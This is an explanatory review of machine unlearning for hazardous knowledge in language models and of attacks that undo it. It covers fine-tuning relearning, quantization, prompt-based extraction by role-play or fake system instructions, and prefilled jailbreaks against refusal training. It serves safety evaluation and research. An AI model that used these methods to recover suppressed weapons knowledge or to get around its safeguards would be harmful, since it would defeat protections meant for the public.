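# Relearning attacks on machine unlearning, and whether removing hazardous knowledge deserves research priority

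## What unlearning hazardous knowledge means and how it is done

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed the idea in 2015, and it first drew attention as a way to comply with privacy laws that let people demand that a company delete their data. Researchers later applied it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, aiming to delete knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

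This second use faces a persistent problem because further training of an unlearned model, known as a relearning attack, tends to bring the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy this way, and Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, restored knowledge by training on public medical articles. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still describes the available solutions as immature. A funder or AI laboratory with a fixed budget for reducing misuse therefore has to decide whether to keep paying for better unlearning or to fund other ways of keeping the same knowledge from people who would abuse it. That decision depends partly on what unlearning methods do inside a model.

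### Weights, activations and why refusal is not enough

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Numbers called weights determine its behaviour, and the models in most unlearning experiments have seven or eight billion of them.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each point compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure called gradient descent, and repeat this a huge number of times. The model picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand. If the training text discusses a virus, some information about that virus ends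 up spread across the weights because it helped to predict the text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text, at a small fraction of the cost.

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations, also called representations or hidden states, are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, while processing a particular input. Some unlearning methods define their goal in terms of output probabilities and others in terms of activations, but all the methods covered here work by changing the weights.

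The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. This makes the model likely to refuse but does not remove the knowledge it would need to comply. The training can be easy to bypass. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a refusal-trained model, complied with 12.4% of a standard set of harmful requests when testers asked directly, and with 84.9% when they also wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for it. Those opening words contained almost no information about the subject, so the substance of the answers must have come from the model's weights.

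Unlearning would close that gap if it worked as intended. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, could not extract hazardous knowledge that the model no longer had. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) made this the central argument for unlearning such knowledge.

### Matching a retrained model or denying a capability

The classical definition of unlearning starts from a comparison with a model that does not exist yet. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set (the data whose knowledge is to go) and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set (the data on which performance must hold up). The ideal result is the model that the developer would have had by training on $R$ alone. Training involves chance, so Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the condition for distributions over models. Unlearning is exact when the distribution of the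 unlearned model $\Theta'$ equals that of the retrained model $\Theta_R$, and approximate when

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance $\tau$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution, and the distance can compare either weights or behaviour. One popular version comes from differential privacy. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it requires $\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$, and the same with the two models exchanged, which for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ means that an observer can hardly tell the unlearned model from the retrained one.

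Retraining meets the definition trivially but takes about as much compute as the original training, so researchers can directly compare unlearned and retrained models only on a small scale. TOFU, a widely used test, consists of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all of them, unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model that never saw those authors.

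This standard fits privacy and copyright well. A person or a publisher can point to the records in dispute, and they are asking for a model that never used those records. The specific records matter here in a way they do not for weapons, because even the fact that somebody's record was in the training data can be a leak, and a copyright complaint may concern the reproduction of one particular text. The legal pressure is real but uneven. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024 and that a court challenge later overturned the decision.

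A laboratory worried about weapons wants the model to be of no help to an attacker, and does not much care which documents taught it virology. Nobody can list every document that contributed, so the forget set is a sample meant to represent the whole domain. This is why Li and colleagues designed their method without access to the test questions, hoping that it would generalise from a limited sample to the rest of the domain.

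A method can achieve either aim without the other. If a developer retrained a model without a given list of papers on pathogens, but textbooks and news articles in the training data contained the same information, the new model would satisfy the definition perfectly and still be dangerous. A method that makes a model produce gibberish whenever virology comes up denies users the capability, but the resulting model behaves nothing like a retrained one, which would write normal sentences and sometimes guess right.

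Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the first aim. Denying a capability, they argue, is a matter of policy, because someone has to decide whether a rule against help with bomb-making covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Their point is fair and matters most for evaluation, since a model that has merely stopped answering can look like one that no longer has the knowledge. Most of the field nevertheless uses the one word for both aims. For someone deciding what to fund, the more useful distinction is between suppression, where the knowledge is still in the weights but the model does not express it, and removal, where the knowledge is no longer there. An attacker who can alter the weights may be able to undo suppression, but after removal would have to teach the model the knowledge again.

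### Methods that push down the probability of an answer

Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning runs with a loss in two parts. A forget term damages performance on the forget set, and a retain term, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, protects everything else. The simplest choice is gradient ascent with a retain term:

$$L(\theta) = -L_F(\theta) + \lambda L_R(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget set and the retain set. The minus sign turns training around. Lowering $L$ now means raising the loss on the forget set, and the hope is that this retraces the steps by which the model learned the material.

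$-L_F$ has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a forget-set answer's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show the consequence in a toy classifier. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct answer and $x$ is the input, then the gradient on the weights for that answer is $(1-p)x$. As $p$ approaches zero, the gradient approaches its full size, even though there is almost nothing left to forget. When they ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU, the quality of forgetting improved briefly and then fell, general performance dropped quickly to zero, and the model ended up writing gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. A retain term usually helps, but on TOFU it did not give a satisfactory balance between forgetting and general performance, even when the task was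 to forget only 10% of the authors.

Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from a technique for training chat models on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred half and treats every item in the forget set as a rejected reply. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability under the original model. The forget term is then

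$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. As the answer becomes improbable the ratio goes to zero, and the loss goes to zero with it and stops. Differentiating shows how the brake works. Each example's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio in the formula. With $\beta = 1$ that factor is 1 at the start, about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and about 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. Examples that the model has already "forgotten" drop out of the training almost by themselves. As $\beta$ approaches zero the brake disappears and gradient ascent returns.

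Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. On TOFU, methods built on NPO were the first to give reasonable results when the forget set was half the data or more. NPO improves stability, but it is less clear that it improves removal, because its loss still measures only how likely the model is to produce certain answers. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues class both gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood.

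### Methods that disrupt activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, defines its loss on activations in the middle of the network. Take one layer, and let $h_\theta(t)$ be the vector of activations there when the model reads token $t$, with $h_0(t)$ the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model. Before training begins, the experimenter draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and keeps it fixed. The loss is

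$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\big\|h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\big\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\big\|^2$$

averaged over the tokens of each text. The first term drags activations on hazardous text towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a vector that means nothing and, for large $c$, is much longer than normal. Later layers cannot make sense of it. The second term holds activations on harmless text where they were.

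An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction chosen to make them resemble a novice's. The developers found on closer testing that the gain came from the vector's length, not its direction, so a random direction works. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as flooding the model's internal channel with noise. It also explains that the direction must stay fixed because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If the experimenter drew a new one at every step, the pushes would not add up, and the activations would stay near their original values.

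In one experiment, they replaced RMU's random direction with one that they had linked to truthful answers. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as far as with the random direction (25.6%), and the model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. A strong, constant signal unrelated to biology had masked the model's knowledge of biology. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RMU finds the stored knowledge and deletes it. Li and colleagues had already suspected this, writing that RMU, which updates only three layers of the network, perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it.

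Circuit breaking is a close relative, and Zou and colleagues present it as an extension of RMU. It is a post-training method that redirects a model's activations on hazardous input so that the model cannot process that input normally. In place of a fixed random target, the forget term uses the cosine similarity between new and original activations:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h_\theta \cdot h_0}{\|h_\theta\|\,\|h_0\|}\right)$$

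This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so training turns the activations until they are perpendicular to their old direction and then stops. Any perpendicular direction will do, and there is no constant $c$ to tune. As before, the retain term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Nearly all the weight is on the rerouting term early in training, and the two terms are weighted equally by the end.

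The data also differ, because the texts to be rerouted are harmful replies of many kinds. The user's request is removed from them so that it does not trigger a refusal, which would hide the activations of interest. The method targets harmful output in general more than knowledge of a subject. In the developers' own 2024 tests, the average success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct across nine attacks and a no-attack condition fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with hardly any loss of conversational quality. The attacks used prompts, input embeddings or activations but not fine-tuning, so the figures do not measure resistance to relearning.

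### WMDP and the first results, 2024

Unlearning weapons-related knowledge became a distinct field when Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark alongside RMU. Laboratories and governments were already testing models for dangerous capabilities, but their tests were private and narrow, and outside researchers had no benchmark for measuring progress. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP as a public substitute, at a cost of more than $200,000. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry.

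The questions are deliberately proxies for hazardous knowledge, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. They are meant to fall between general science, which a model should keep, and instructions for weapons, which nobody should publish. A question might cover a precursor to dangerous knowledge, a related topic or one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, additional experts screened the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive content, and the consortium had the whole set assessed against US export-control rules.

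A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to assist an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine facts into a working plan. To check the proxy, the developers withheld 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy for one model and one method. It is harder to establish whether a low score also shows that the knowledge is gone.

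For RMU the forget sets were research papers in biology and passages on offensive security from the code-hosting site GitHub. The developers left chemistry alone, unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. The results, in per cent, looked impressive at the time:

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cyber, before → after | General knowledge (MMLU), before → after | Virology questions in MMLU, before → after |
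|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

Guessing would score 25%, and the scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to that level. General knowledge, which MMLU measures with exam-style questions across many subjects, barely declined. Three older unlearning methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that reduced the biology score most only brought it down to 43.8%, and it lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

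The last column shows that unlearning also removed harmless knowledge. Scores on ordinary virology fell along with those on hazardous virology, and Zephyr-7B's score on general computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. Part of the cause was the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia articles. The developers had assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text. Training on similar material risked teaching the model the hazardous knowledge again, which in 2026 looks like an early sign of the relearning problem.

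Two robustness tests suggested that the knowledge was gone, but both provide limited evidence. In the first, the developers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer off a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. However, RMU deliberately scrambles activations, and Deeb and Roger point out that a linear probe can miss information that is still in the weights. In the second, the developers ran an automated jailbreak search on Yi-34B. The search broke the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end chip. This test used only two prompts.

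Li and colleagues also reported, in an appendix, that fine-tuning on the cyber forget set restored the cyber score. They did not count this against the method, because they had designed it for closed-weight models, which people can use only through a developer's or a host's service. The provider can apply unlearning just before serving the model, even after a customer has fine-tuned it. Nobody can ensure this for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and Li and colleagues said their work did not address relearning in such models.

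Funders could instead support pretraining data filtering, tamper resistance or access restriction. Pretraining data filtering leaves hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which requires developers to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run begins. Tamper resistance research tries to make safeguards withstand more modification of a model's weights or activations, for example by making hostile fine-tuning slower or more difficult. Access restriction limits who may use a model, a capability or a dataset. For example, a developer might offer the full version of a model only to approved virologists and security professionals.

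## Recovering removed knowledge by fine-tuning

Since Li and colleagues' fine-tuning test on cyber questions, other groups have run many relearning attacks, nearly all with the same structure. The researchers test a model on questions about some subject, make the model unlearn it, and test again to confirm that the score has fallen. Then, as an attacker would, they fine-tune the unlearned model on some chosen text, called the relearning data, and ask the same questions a third time.

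The meaning of a higher score after fine-tuning depends largely on the relearning data. If the data contain the answers, the model may have just learned them, as any model would. If the data cover the subject without giving the answers, or are unrelated to it, unlearning probably only suppressed the answers, which remained in the model's weights.

### The recovered fraction

Experimenters use different models and tests, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. A better measure is the share of the lost accuracy that the attack brings back:

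$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{A_{\text{relearned}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the same questions. Suppose a model answers 65% of them correctly at first, 30% after unlearning and 58% after the attack. Unlearning took away 35 percentage points and the attack returned 28, so the recovered fraction is 28/35, or 0.8. A value of 0 means that the attack achieved nothing, and 1 means that it completely reversed the unlearning. Values above 1 are possible if the relearning data taught the model something it had never known.

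Some researchers instead report relearned accuracy as a share of original accuracy, as Deeb and Roger did with their figure of 88%. This share is easier to read but makes attacks look stronger than they are, because guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, which is already half of an original score of 50%. The recovered fraction avoids this problem by subtracting the unlearned score from both accuracies. It becomes unreliable when unlearning barely lowered the score, because the denominator is then close to zero and a few lucky guesses can change the result a lot.

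### Relearning from the forget set

The most direct attack fine-tunes the model on part of the data it was supposed to forget, called the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, 2026) ran one such attack on 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each unlearned with a different method. They fine-tuned every copy for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, then measured its accuracy on the WMDP biology and cyber questions. Accuracy rose by 27.4 percentage points for the copy unlearned with RMU and by 30.2 for the copy unlearned with Adaptive-RMU, a later variant.

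By a rough estimate, fine-tuning on fifty documents undid nearly all of the effect that RMU and Adaptive-RMU had on the benchmark. Ataee and Triantafillou report the drop in accuracy from unlearning as a percentage of the original accuracy. The drop was 48.4% for RMU, 53.9% for Adaptive-RMU and 55.1% for gradient ascent, which reduced the model to guessing. If guessing scores 25%, the original accuracy must have been about 56%. That means RMU removed about 27 points and Adaptive-RMU about 30, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of them in both cases.

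Some of the other copies regained almost nothing. Three methods had hardly lowered the score in the first place, so there was almost nothing to recover. Three more, including gradient ascent with and without a retain term, had severely damaged the model. They increased its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts what comes next) on Wikipedia text by a factor of roughly a hundred to a thousand, and the attack restored at most 1.2 points of accuracy. A low recovered fraction is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model first lost the hazardous knowledge and kept its other abilities.

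Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for changes inside the models that might predict how much knowledge an attack would recover. They measured how sensitive the loss on hazardous text was to a small change in each weight, before and after unlearning. Copies in which this sensitivity had changed more tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The study had only 11 copies, and part of the correlation is built in, since a method that does nothing to a model leaves nothing to regain. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a large internal change as proof of removal. RMU and Adaptive-RMU had clearly altered how the model handled hazardous text, but fine-tuning restored the knowledge.

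Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) had already found similar weakness with a broader set of attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested a range of unlearning methods against five attacks that work through the model's input and six that tamper with its weights or activations. Fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, each a single update of the weights on a small batch of text. The success of tampering attacks also gave a conservative estimate of how well held-out input attacks would work. This makes fine-tuning a useful stress test even for a developer who never intends to release the weights.

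Newer methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains a model to spread its prediction for each token in the forget set over more of the vocabulary, until the spread, measured as entropy, reaches 70% of its maximum. Before each forgetting step, it trains the model for a few steps on the retain set to repair any damage. On the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models, BLADE reduced the average probability of the answers about TOFU's fictitious authors to between 0.2% and 1.5%, depending on how many authors it had to remove. The probability was 12% to 17% in a model retrained without those authors. BLADE also did well against paraphrased questions and jailbreaks.

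Then Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget set for one pass. Their method's combined score for forgetting and general ability fell, as did that of PDU, the strongest competing method. They suspect that the unlearning training moves the model only just far enough to remove the traces of the forget set, with no margin against an attacker.

This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may appear. They ran the attack with only one random seed, and the forget set contains the answers to the test questions, so a single pass could have taught the model the biographies again. Running the same attack on a model retrained without those biographies would show how much of the recovery is ordinary learning. Whether the model recovered or relearned the answers may matter less to someone defending it, because the attacker gets them either way, though an attacker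 who already has the forget set needs the model less.

### Relearning from related public text

Hu and colleagues designed their experiments so that the models could not learn the answers from the fine-tuning data. They wanted data that did not contain the answers and that an outsider could easily find. For WMDP, they applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned both on general background related to 15 of the benchmark's questions. A language model wrote this text, which was then checked to remove passages that gave an answer away.

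A harder test than multiple choice used 70 WMDP questions with the options removed, so the model had to write its own answers. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning, close to the level before unlearning.

They repeated the test on Zephyr-7B with unlearning done through LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone. They also attacked a copy unlearned with RMU and gave it both written and multiple-choice questions. The recovered fractions below follow from their scores:

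| Unlearning method | Test | Original | Unlearned | Relearned | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (LoRA) | Written answers, 1–10 | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term (LoRA) | Written answers, 1–10 | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| NPO (LoRA) | Written answers, 1–10 | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |
| RMU | Multiple choice, % | 51.77 | 30.86 | 48.12 | 0.83 |
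| RMU | Written answers, 1–10 | 5.92 | 1.89 | 2.24 | 0.09 |

NPO's braking term did not protect the model here. Fine-tuning restored more than four fifths of the knowledge removed by each of the three methods that lower the probability of answers.

The RMU results are harder to interpret because the same relearned model recovered 0.83 of its multiple-choice score but only 0.09 of its written score. Most of its written answers were one repeated token, which is of little use to someone who wants an explanation. But this protection depended on the attacker not knowing how RMU had changed the model. When Hu and colleagues used knowledge of the altered layer in a modified attack, the written score rose to 4.84, a recovered fraction of 0.73, while multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.29%, a fraction of 0.45. Anyone relying on a single test could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either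 version of the attack.

GPT-4's scores are also limited, because they measure how well an answer appears to address the question, and no virologist checked whether the relearned answers were correct. Fluency alone was not enough for a high score, since GPT-4 gave a 1 to a fluent answer based on a misunderstanding of the question. These scores therefore show that relevant content came back, but they are weaker evidence that the content was accurate.

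The experiments on harmless material allow tighter control. On TOFU, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, forget ten fictitious authors covered by 200 question-and-answer pairs. They then fine-tuned the model on data that mentioned only one book by each author and tested whether it could name the others. After light unlearning, this attack recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time.

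As a control, they gave the same relearning data to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on the invented authors. It produced none of the missing titles, which rules out guesswork based on one known book.

*Who's Harry Potter*, another unlearning benchmark, gave a similar result. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the novels and on discussion of them, then unlearned the material by training the model on substitute words. For relearning, they used a book with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The model named Hermione again when asked which character campaigned for the rights of house-elves. After light unlearning, the attack's success rate was also above 70%.

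In a separate test, they trained a chat version of the model to memorise eight paragraphs of one novel, then made it unlearn them. Fine-tuning it on general facts about the three main characters brought back some passages word for word. The same fine-tuning did not help a model that had never memorised the paragraphs. Its overlap with the original text was 0.141 with the fine-tuning and 0.145 without it.

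Hu and colleagues found that knowledge was harder to recover after longer unlearning. Unlearning for longer is therefore an obvious defence, but judging by Ataee and Triantafillou's ruined models, it would probably damage the model badly. More relearning did not always help the attacker. With one TOFU model, the success rate fell from 40% after 30 steps to 20% after 60, as the model began to imitate the relearning data and invent titles similar to the one it had just read. An experimenter who tries only one attack setting can easily miss the best one and overestimate how well unlearning has held up.

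To see why related text works, Hu and colleagues tested a simpler case. They had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then made it forget the male names until it never produced the pair. The relearning data contained the lists only up to "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared. Training on this data could still restore the pair, and did so more often when the original data had repeated it more. When the original data had contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of relearning restored it in every test. The rate was 97% with five repetitions, 23% with three, and zero with one.

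If real text behaves the same way, the best-connected knowledge in a field should be the easiest to recover, and an isolated detail that appeared once in the training data should be the hardest. That would be a mixed result for a defender, because much of virology is densely connected and publicly described, but some of the details that matter most to an attacker may be rare.

### Relearning from unrelated text

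Researchers disagree most about whether the relearning data need to be related to the forgotten subject. Hu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned WMDP through gradient ascent and fine-tuned it on several kinds of text. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 24.7% before relearning. General background text raised it to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German, so the effect does not depend much on sharing words with the questions. Gibberish left accuracy at 25.1%, about the level of random guessing.

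By contrast, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on just ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material recovered most of the capability that RMU had removed. They also recovered it without fine-tuning, by removing particular directions from the model's activations.

The two groups attacked different unlearning methods, which probably explains much of their disagreement. The masking signal that Dang and colleagues describe in RMU depends on the few layers the method changed, and almost any further training may disturb those layers enough to weaken it. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of particular words in particular contexts, so recovering the knowledge may require text that uses similar associations. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits both sets of results.

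A model damaged by gradient ascent often cannot write a sentence. Background text on viruses could help such a model in two ways, by restoring its knowledge of the subject and by restoring its ordinary English. Hu and colleagues' comparison on WMDP cannot separate these effects, because its "unrelated" text was gibberish rather than coherent English about another subject, such as cookery or football.

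The experiment with names suggests that relearning works better the closer the data are to the original lists, with no sharp line between related and unrelated text. Lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of female names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also restored it only 9% of the time, even though it contained the key word.

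A more decisive experiment would take models unlearned with RMU and models unlearned with gradient ascent, fine-tune both on the same ordinary, off-topic English, and give them the same tests. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore knowledge removed by some methods. A developer who wanted to rely on unlearning would have to show that their method resists this, because a fine-tuning service can filter customers' data for virology but has no reason to block text about football.

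### Recovery by rounding the weights

Removed knowledge can also return without any relearning data. People who run models on ordinary hardware often quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.314 to 0.311, both numbers will usually round to the same value, so quantization erases the change.

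Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods that include a constraint to protect general ability in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. At full precision, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After compression to four bits, they kept 83%.

The constraint that keeps the model useful seems to be part of the problem, because it keeps changes to the weights small, and rounding erases small changes. A developer could make larger changes, but these would be more likely to damage the model's other knowledge. Many people also quantize models with no intention of attacking them, so a user could restore hazardous knowledge without noticing. Not every unlearned model may fail in this way, but a developer releasing weights should at least test the compressed versions that people are likely to use.

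### Small models, proxy questions and modest attackers

These experiments used small models. Hu and colleagues' largest model had eight billion parameters, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran their relearning test on models with one and three billion. Ataee and Triantafillou examined the internal effects of unlearning on a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, but ran the relearning attack only on Llama-3.1-8B.

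It is unclear in which direction model size would change the results. A larger model may store the same fact in more places, which would make the fact harder to remove. Unlearning settings may also not carry over between models, since RMU clearly changed the Llama models but had almost no measurable effect on Qwen3-32B.

Another weakness is that WMDP is only a proxy, and even the original models answered only about half of its questions correctly. Recovering that score shows that the model has regained facts, but nobody has measured whether the fine-tuned model could guide someone through a long and difficult project.

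A different limitation of TOFU and the Harry Potter experiments is that much of the knowledge they test entered the model through a short round of fine-tuning just before the experimenters tried to remove it. Knowledge learned throughout pretraining may be harder to remove and easier to restore, or the reverse. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say they have not tested BLADE on a domain as broad as unsafe biology.

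The attacks also took little effort. Ataee and Triantafillou used one fixed budget and acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Most of the other attacks used a few articles, a few dozen steps or a single pass through a small dataset. A real attacker with the weights could try many settings and keep the best result. The successful attacks are more convincing because they needed so little effort, but surviving one of these attacks is only weak evidence that an unlearning method is robust.

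## Recovering removed knowledge through prompts and supplied text

Relearning and quantization both change a model's weights, which most users cannot do. They use the model through a service, so they can recover removed knowledge only through the prompt. This is in-context recovery, and it covers two things that people often confuse.

A prompt can draw out knowledge that is still in the weights, for example by asking for it in a way that the unlearning did not cover. If this works, the unlearning has failed. A prompt can also supply knowledge that the model lacks, for example by including a textbook chapter and asking the model to apply it. A correct answer in that case is not evidence of failure, because the same prompt would work on a model that had never learned the material.

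An experimenter can check whether a prompt recovers knowledge left in the model or supplies it by giving the same prompt to a model that never trained on the material, much as Hu and colleagues did with their relearning data. Many prompts do some of both. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and a leading question may reveal part of the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), which the UK government's AI Security Institute presents on its website, found that some tests add enough information to teach the model the material again, and recommends that tests add as little as possible.

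### Prompts that draw out forgotten answers

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 of TOFU's fictitious authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of these leave the weights unchanged and try to suppress the knowledge with extra prompt material. Both did badly as the number of authors to forget rose from 2 to 20, so the researchers attacked only the four methods that change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO) and AltPO, which also rewards the model for plausible substitute answers.

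These four methods had worked fairly well by the usual measure, Forget Quality, which compares a model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a model trained without that data. On its scale from 0 to 1, the scores ranged from 0.765 for RMU to 0.999 for SimNPO when there were two authors to forget.

A second language model then attacked the unlearned models with eight families of prompts, rewriting those that failed and trying again. A third model compared each response with the correct answer and gave it a leakage score between 0 and 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. With 40 questions about the two authors, this made 320 responses for each method. The success rates, in per cent, were:

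| Family of prompts | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Fake system instruction | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
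| Completing a passage | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Mean of all eight families | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

Before unlearning, the same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time, so unlearning lowered the rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. Direct questions, which mostly ask for a full factual answer, did about as well as role-play. This suggests that Forget Quality and the attack results differ partly because they measure different things, and only partly because of clever prompting.

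Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) has the same eight authors as the paper and describes the same study, so it does not independently confirm the 84.3% figure.

The success rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with seven of the verdicts. In one disagreement, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, but the response still scored 0.739. There was also one error in the other direction, a correct answer that scored 0.190 and so did not count.

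Other answers were correct but easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a SimNPO model correctly gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City. A model that had never read his biography might well give the same answer. The paper doesn't report the success rate against such a model, so readers can't tell how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% reflects memory and how much reflects guesswork, generous scoring and repeated attempts.

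RMU's average is the highest, but it is especially doubtful because none of the three RMU responses in the audit clearly revealed the answer. In two, the model invented a career in computer programming for a novelist. The third got partial credit for describing how an author's LGBTQ+ identity had influenced his work, but the question had already mentioned that identity. Ten hand-picked responses cannot give an error rate, but they are a reason not to conclude that RMU leaks the most of the four methods.

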